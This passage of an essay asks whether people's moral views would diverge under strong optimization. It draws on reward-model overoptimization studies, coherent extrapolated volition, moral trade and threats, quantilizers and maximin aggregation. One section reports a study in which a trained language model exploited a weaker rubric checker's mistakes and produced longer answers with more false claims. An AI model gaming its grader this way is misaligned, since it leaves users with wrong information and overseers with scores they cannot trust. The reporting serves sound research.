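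Once K exceeds log M, more optimization doesn't help without more comparisons. The greatest possible improvement is proportional to the square root of log M, so doubling it means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Like the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, their theory assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, but the formula also fitted real reward models that could generalize between answers.

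Which answers people compare also matters a great deal. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a judge whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A common form of training scales an answer's probability in proportion to e^(u/β), where u is the answer's score and a smaller β means more pressure. The top tenth of answers make up 15% of the trained model's output at β = 1, 63% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.02. Under strong pressure, the output therefore depends almost entirely on how the judge ranks the best answers.

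Suppose Green ranks a large pool of answers exactly as Red does, except that she reverses the order of the best tenth. They disagree about a random pair only if both answers are in that tenth, so they agree on 99% of pairs. But Green's favourite is the answer Red ranks last in that tenth. If she reverses the other nine-tenths instead, they agree on only 19% of pairs but have the same favourite.

Green's favourite in the first case is still better than 90% of the pool by Red's standards. How bad that is for Red depends on what the pool contains, as it does with a random draw.

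Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea by having a language model write a rubric, or list of grading criteria, for each question and training another model to satisfy it. On health questions, the trained model beat a stronger competitor 21.7% of the time. This rose only to 22.4% when the rubric writer first compared two good answers and added criteria that told them apart. It rose to 26.5% when the writer compared two excellent answers, and to 34.4% with four varied pairs of excellent answers. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which may have increased these gains.

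Questions about stealing from the poor or visiting the sick mostly compare something good with something bad. If moral views behave like these judges, we can learn little from such questions about what people would choose under strong optimization pressure. Asking people to compare several futures they already consider excellent would be more useful.

### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can also change a judge's verdict. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, another AI model checked each answer against a rubric written for that question. The researchers then used a panel of three large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to compare the trained model with the original.

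In one medical run, the judges on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The two ways of judging must therefore have given opposite verdicts on at least 64% of the questions.

Without the rubric, the judges rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how the average changed from the original model to the trained one.

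| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. A doctor can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way for an answer to be long-winded or subtly false. After training, the model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which sacrifices whatever its objective omits, but the researchers found only a correlation and did not change the rubrics to test whether the weighting caused these changes.

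The model that checked the answers in this run had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria when the researchers tested it on the original model's medical answers. They also tried a weaker checker, which had agreed on 83%, and the language model increasingly learned to exploit its mistakes. Early in the medical training with the weaker checker, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met. By the end, the figure was 65%. With the better checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

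The panel also consists of AI models, which may have blind spots, but the result holds even if the panel is wrong. It requires only that the same judges approve of the outcome by one standard and reject it by another that is supposed to measure the same thing. Before training, a complete answer and a good answer may have looked like nearly the same goal.

### Routine requests and conflicts between values

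If Alexander is right, AI models from different companies should behave alike on routine requests and differ when values conflict. The evidence for the two halves of this prediction comes from separate studies.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues took pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 and had AI models write requests that force a choice between the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a new computer system will halve costs. The researchers gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

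At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and most models did in more than 70,000. Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's emphasized emotional depth, and those from OpenAI and xAI favoured efficiency.

These numbers don't show that the models would have agreed about ordinary requests, because every scenario was written to create a conflict. The selection also favoured scenarios that drew different responses, so the shares are probably higher than for a random set of value conflicts.

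Sharing a set of principles did not remove the disagreement. Three AI models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Any two of them gave the same verdict only 68 to 77% of the time. For example, one response was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. One model found nothing false in it, while another judged that leaving out established science broke the rule about accuracy. Sunstein's judges, who agree on freedom of speech, have the same difficulty applying it.

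*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models often give similar answers even to open-ended questions, sometimes in the same words. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. When they collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% still counted as similar by the original threshold. Pairs of the models' actual answers met that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared question may not explain all of the similarity.

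It is also unclear whether models are becoming more alike. *Utility Engineering* (2025) finds that larger models have more similar preferences, and suggests this is because they learn from similar text. But Christian and colleagues found that the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grows with the size of the Gemma and Llama models. Both findings can be true, since two models can become more alike overall while differing more on one value.

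### How far the analogy goes

Reward models show that learners can take different rules from the same examples, as Alexander guessed children do. Training on the same comparisons produced different judges when only the random seed differed, and a bias towards freedom or love remained after training on tens of thousands of shared examples. People may not diverge in this way because, as Carlsmith points out, they have similar bodies and upbringings. Nobody knows whether two people are more or less alike than two models with different pretraining.

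Much of the disagreement between reward models is error. They are all trained to predict the same human choices, and larger models with more data predict them more accurately. Red and Green aren't trying to predict the same thing, so their disagreement need not shrink as they learn more. But Red may have had better reasons for his views than a random seed, and he can explain them to Green and change Green's mind.

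The judges also agreed on only 78% of ordinary pairs, not the 99.9% Alexander has in mind, so these experiments can't show what would happen to people who hardly ever disagree. The experiments don't come close to an extreme case either, because the worst outcome for one judge when another chooses is a bad summary of a Reddit post, which a person can read and throw away.

These experiments measure how bad each side finds the other's choice, a measurement we lack for people. The result depended on the kind of optimization pressure. When one judge picked from a limited number of normal answers, the other judges still got about three-quarters of the benefit, even though they usually had a different favourite. When training created new kinds of answers, the result could be worse by another judge's standards than if the training had stopped much earlier. A powerful agent would be doing something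 closer to this kind of training than to picking from normal answers.

The idea of a shared error is harder to apply to morality. Everyone can see that an assistant shouldn't turn half its answers into lists, because people can compare the answers with what they wanted. If all humans extrapolated their moral views to some extreme case in the same way, a moral realist could still say they were all mistaken, but nobody would have an outside standard to check against. A subjectivist like Alexander might not call it a mistake at all.

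Even reward models can score an answer inconsistently when the question is reversed. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, which makes it more stable than a person. But when Christian and colleagues asked for the best thing ever and then for the worst, the second ranking was not the exact reverse of the first. "Sonder", a recently invented word for the realization that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own, scored highly as an answer to both.

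## Whether reflection, bargaining or restraint can preserve agreement

Unlike reward models, people can do something about their disagreements. Mr. Red and Ms. Green could postpone the decision and think for much longer, make a deal that gives each of them part of what they want, or agree that nobody should optimize any value function very hard.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want on reflection. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together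 and were closer to the people they wish they were.

Sometimes this overrules what a person wants now. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, his volition doesn't include the murder.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and Yudkowsky describes several possible obstacles to agreement. "Spread" means nobody can predict what a person would end up wanting. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. gjm's test, rerunning someone's life to see whether the answer changes, would measure spread. The strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a clear and strong preference of 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak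 and muddled preference of 60%.

The proposal also demands less agreement for preventing something than for bringing it about. For example, people's distant future selves might value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this could justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should ask its programmers or shut down safely rather than guess.

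This asymmetry fits the population experiments by Caviola and colleagues, in which Americans agreed more about huge unhappy civilizations than about huge happy ones. An AI that looked mainly for objections might therefore find more agreement than one that looked for a shared ideal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of the proposal, gives the example that nearly all extrapolated humans might want to avoid becoming paperclips. Such agreement rules out a terrible future but does not determine which future would be good.

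Yudkowsky soon doubted whether programmers should build these rules in from the start, because a system that requires compromise on everything makes it hard to adopt a better one. With or without the rules, extrapolated volition is a procedure for finding out whether people would agree and provides no evidence that they would.

### Whether people would converge

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, starts from the claim that only a narrow range of futures is near-best. People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

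To reach such a future without bargaining, most people with power would have to form an accurate view of what makes a future good and care enough to act on it. They would also have to want what is good, whatever that turns out to be. This last condition excludes someone who wants to help the poor but wouldn't change course on learning that something else mattered more.

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives an optimistic view of moral convergence. It predicts that people will agree on questions like whether slavery is wrong, and disagree mostly on questions like which ice cream is best, where everyone can choose for themselves. It points out that human brains are very similar and that people have already converged a lot on morality.

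Forethought gives several reasons to discount past convergence. People today learned modern values, so they naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Those values may have spread because of who won wars or because they suited industrial economies, and neither cause has to continue. Some agreement is also a response to pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government pushed it to stop. Its president then announced a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The convergence is also less general than it looks, because countries tended to move further apart on most of the questions that the World Values Survey has kept asking since 1981.

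Much moral progress also came from people who protested their own mistreatment. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will never exist. A company could design digital minds that enjoy serving it and never complain. Two people who both condemn slavery might disagree about whether this is slavery. The line between slavery questions and ice cream questions may therefore be hard to draw in the most important cases.

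Forethought compares reflection to a long walk. If two people start from the same spot in directions that differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and almost two miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. That assumption fails if moral concepts resemble addition, or if Parfit is right that the different traditions are climbing the same mountain.

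Moral realism would provide such a pull. Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI, includes a realist view in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. On that view, most intelligent beings share similar preferences because there are facts about what to prefer and advanced civilizations tend to discover them.

Forethought agrees that realism makes convergence more likely but doubts that it would be enough. The truth about morality might be strange and unwelcome. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people already accept that they should give more to charity but don't.

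Without moral facts, it is hard to see what would bring people to exactly the same view. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians splitting into factions, each with a slightly different idea of perfect pleasure. He quotes Yudkowsky's point that reality doesn't correct values the way it corrects false beliefs. An engineer with a wrong theory of bridges will see one fall down, but a hedonist who fills a galaxy with the wrong kind of pleasure will see no comparable failure.

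People would also have to choose how to reflect. For example, two people might both find the total view attractive and the Repugnant Conclusion awful. One trusts simple principles more than reactions to particular cases, so she keeps the total view and accepts the conclusion. The other trusts her reaction to the case more, so she rejects the total view. Neither has made a factual or logical mistake. They could ask which method they would prefer after reflecting on it, but they would need a method for that reflection too.

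For these reasons, Forethought finds it less plausible that humans would converge with each other while aliens and AIs would not. Shared human preferences seem too weak to lead everyone to the same tiny target, so either something about the world makes very different minds converge or even humans diverge. This argument is good when applied to whether people would choose the same best outcome, but much weaker when applied to whether they would find each other's choices acceptable. Shared preferences could keep people from choosing outcomes that horrify others without making them agree on an ideal.

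### Whether people would reflect well

Forethought expects that with advanced AI, each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, some lasting millions of years, and that AI would clear up many factual errors and simple mistakes in reasoning. This would remove some moral disagreement. For example, two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia may only disagree about its effects.

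But people may not want to follow the advice of a more reflective version of themselves. A man might buy his wife a birthday present even though he suspects that, after enough ethical reflection, he would spend the money on strangers. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Many people would probably regard a version of themselves that had thought for a million years as alien and as having no authority over them.

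Dai doubts that longer debate would help by itself, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. People can object to every argument and reply to every objection, so the number of arguments grows exponentially. Philosophers who have read the same literature already reach different conclusions. Dai thinks the solution may require a breakthrough in understanding how philosophical reasoning works that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. People also adopt moral positions partly to gain status, and they seldom admit it.

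AI could make this worse. Developers can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but they have no quick test for good philosophy. Dai worries that AI will become better at producing persuasive arguments than at finding correct ones, and that different systems will give different answers to different people. *Embedded Agency* describes a related problem for any agent that builds a more intelligent successor. The successor has to learn or respect the goals of the original agent, which is less intelligent, easy to manipulate, and may be thinking in the wrong concepts.

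In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai compares human values to machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. There seems to be no reason to expect human values to be free of this weakness. If they share it, even an AI that sincerely tried to help could corrupt people's values by exposing them to arguments and experiences that no one has faced before.

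The little evidence about reflection on extreme outcomes doesn't show people moving steadily towards agreement. When Schubert and colleagues reminded British participants to consider the long-term consequences of extinction, people who had mostly agreed became evenly split. Reading a one-sentence reminder is very different from thinking for years, but even two years of discussion didn't bring Benjamin's hospital ethics committee to a rule on blood transfusions.

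### Deals between people who still disagree

People who never come to share an ideal can still bargain. If Red and Green each control half of the available resources, have linear views and see no value in each other's ideal, each can get 50% of the maximum by devoting their half to their own ideal. But if they discover a hybrid good that each values 80% as much as their own ideal, they can each get 80% by devoting all the resources to it.

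In Forethought's example, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. They might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Each side can rate such a hybrid as a percentage of the value it would get from using the same resources for its own ideal. In general, the hybrid is better than dividing the resources if the two percentages add up to more than 100. If each side rates it at 40%, both do better with their own half.

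Even a small minority can gain a lot from a good hybrid. Suppose Red controls 90% of the resources and Green 10%. If each spends their share on their own ideal, Red gets 90% of their maximum and Green gets 10%. They could instead spend half of all resources on a hybrid that gives each of them 80% as much value as their own ideal, and the other half on Red's ideal. Red would still get 90%, and Green would get 40%. Since Red gains nothing from that deal, Red could offer to spend only a quarter of the resources on the hybrid and the rest on Red's ideal. Red would then get 95% and Green 20%.

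Moral trade is an exchange in which at least one side is trying to make the world better by its own standards. Someone who cares about recycling might promise to stop littering if a neighbour who hates litter starts to recycle. The gains are largest when the two sides want different things. If most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way and a few total utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible, the majority can keep this galaxy and let the utilitarians have the other 20 billion galaxies. Both groups then get nearly everything they want. Groups can also trade when they care about different places or differ in patience or tolerance for risk.

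People with similar moral outlooks can have less to trade. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob both value worship above everything else but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about nature. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other, but either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia because she doesn't need the same things.

If people have linear views and only a very specific arrangement of matter comes close to the best on each view, a hybrid will probably be worth little on either. Compromise may then do no more than reduce risk. For example, suppose Red values happiness twice as much as beauty, Green values beauty twice as much as happiness, and they can produce any amounts of happiness (a) and beauty (b) within the limit a + b ≤ 1. An even split gives each of them 75% of their maximum. Tossing a coin to decide who chooses gives each an equal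 chance of 100% and 50%, which also averages 75%. If the limit is instead a² + b² ≤ 1, the even split gives each of them 95%, while the coin toss averages 90%.

Linear views may also become more common as people get richer and spend a larger share of their wealth on things they always want more of. Those could include other people's welfare, which is a reason for optimism, but they could also include shrines to themselves or a collection of galaxies. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away roughly $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of their income if they earn 5% on their wealth.

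The timing of a deal matters because people who bargain while they still want ordinary comforts may settle for those and let others have the distant galaxies. Once they are rich enough to take comfort for granted, they may want the galaxies too. Deals also require several parties with power. If a dictator controls everything, people with other views have nothing to offer. A majority that can pass any law may ban what a minority values most instead of bargaining over it.

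MacAskill once estimated that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is less than 1% of what it could be. After working through the arguments about convergence and trade, he raised the estimate to between 5% and 10%. Even the higher estimate implies that people will probably miss most of what they could have had.

### Threats

The ability to make binding agreements also makes threats more effective. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Unlike a trade, which leaves both sides better off than if they had never met, a threat leaves Bob worse off even if Alice never carries it out.

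Suppose Bob has a linear view and controls half of all resources. He thinks a unit of resources spent on cruelty does 20 times as much harm as his best use of a unit does good. If Alice spends 1% of all resources on cruelty, the value of the outcome on his view falls from 50% to 30% of the maximum, so he would be better off giving her up to 20% of all resources to prevent it. If she spends 3%, the value falls to −10%, and he would prefer an empty universe.

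The table summarizes Forethought's view of how likely trade is to produce a mostly great future, meaning one worth more than half as much as the best feasible future. The middle column assumes that people carry out enough threats to use up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| How the correct view scores futures | With some threats carried out | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, bad subtracted from good first, bad not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
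| Upper limit, bad subtracted from good first, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, good and bad scored separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit, bad not much weightier | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| No upper limit, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Preventing threats makes the biggest difference to bounded views, which are otherwise the easiest to satisfy. A legal system that reliably prevented threats might solve the problem, but Forethought isn't sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last. People who would never threaten anyone can also lose most of their resources to people who would. There is little public research on this, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

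### Choosing from the top instead of the best

Red and Green could also limit how hard anyone optimizes, for example by using a quantilizer. This agent starts from a baseline, such as the plans people would ordinarily consider and the probability of each. It ranks these options by a value function, then picks at random from the top fraction q, using the baseline probabilities, instead of taking the best one.

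Jessica Taylor's bound limits the expected harm from this. If the agent keeps only the top fraction q of the baseline, each remaining option becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the agent never chooses any other option. The expected harm of the agent's choice is therefore at most 1/q times that of a baseline choice, as long as no option's harm is negative.

Suppose one in a million ordinary plans would be a disaster by Red's standards. If Green's agent picks at random from the 1% of these plans that Green scores highest, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. If a disastrous plan ranked highest, an agent that maximized Green's score would choose it every time.

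The bound holds whatever Red's values are and however heavy the tail of his disagreement with Green is. This matters because nobody knows the shape of that tail. The table applies the method to a pool of a million options in two earlier examples, one with normal scores and a correlation of 0.9 and the other with heavy-tailed disagreement. The figures are rough averages of how much better the chosen option is than a random one.

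| | Green's gain | Red's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, Green's favourite | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Normal scores, random choice from Green's top 1% | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Heavy-tailed disagreement, Green's favourite | More than 100 | 0.03 |
| Heavy-tailed disagreement, random choice from Green's top 1% | 3 | 2.3 |

When the disagreement is mild, restraint makes both Green and Red lose almost half of what they could have gained. When the disagreement has a heavy tail, restraint gives Red nearly everything he could get from Green's choice, but Green loses almost all of what she could have gained. She has little reason to accept restraint unless Red accepts the same limit or she fears that he might be the one who chooses.

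The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If an agent makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A larger q makes each decision safer but also makes the agent choose more like an ordinary person.

### Protecting the view that does worst

One of Alexander's readers proposed that the agent keep optimizing but change the target, scoring each option by every moral view on a list and picking the option whose lowest score is highest. If Red's ideal is worth 100% to him and nothing to Green, Green's ideal is the reverse, and the hybrid is worth 80% to both, the agent picks the hybrid. Unlike the outcome of a bargain, this choice doesn't depend on who owns what.

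The result depends on how one compares scores between views. Carlsmith's two friends, a classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian, could face a choice between an empty universe and a very happy one that contains a little suffering. The classical utilitarian scores possible universes from −100 to 100, and the negative utilitarian scores them from −1,000 to 0. Both give the empty universe 0. The table also shows their scores on a scale where each view's worst possible universe is 0 and its best is 1.

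| | Empty universe | Happy universe with a little suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian, original scale | 0 | 98 |
| Negative utilitarian, original scale | 0 | −1 |
| Classical utilitarian, converted scale | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Negative utilitarian, converted scale | 1 | 0.999 |

On the original scales, the lowest score is 0 for the empty universe and −1 for the happy one, so the rule chooses the empty universe. On the converted scale, the lowest score is 0.5 for the empty universe and 0.99 for the happy one, so the rule chooses the happy one. Both scales seem reasonable, and each friend has an obvious motive to argue for one of them.

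Somebody must also decide which views belong on the list. Under this rule, one view with extreme demands can outweigh all the others, and a view left off the list has no protection. The agent is also still under full optimization pressure, so it can exploit any error that all the listed value functions share. The five reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues all learned to give higher scores to answers written as lists, so an agent that maximized the lowest of their scores would have had no reason to avoid lists.

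### Where to start from

Quantilizers work without a common scale, but they need a baseline that everyone considers reasonably safe. For everyday decisions, this could be what competent people usually do. But people kill about 200 million chickens a day, and someone who considers this a catastrophe won't be much reassured by a guarantee that a quantilizer will do at most 100 times as much harm as usual.

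The problem is harder for decisions about galaxies, because people have no usual way of making such decisions. If the baseline is a random arrangement of matter, almost every option is lifeless, including almost every option in the top 1%. If the baseline is to leave other galaxies alone, a total utilitarian will consider that an enormous loss, while a negative utilitarian may welcome it. Red and Green can agree on restraint only if they already roughly agree on what counts as doing nothing unusual.

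*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't need to build AI systems with long-term goals that anyone would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. An AI that helps with limited tasks and accepts correction doesn't need a complete and correct theory of the good. Building this kind of AI would leave the largest moral choices open, which makes sense if people don't yet have settled views about them.

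Carlsmith also warns against judging people by what they would do with absolute power. Anyone who applies that test strictly will end up trusting nobody, including their own future self, whose values might shift slightly after they read a book or fall in love. Seizing power at once would then seem safest, and everyone else could reason the same way. If Green expects Red to hold back, she has less reason to seize control before he does. But an agreement to hold back protects them only if each can check that the other is keeping it.
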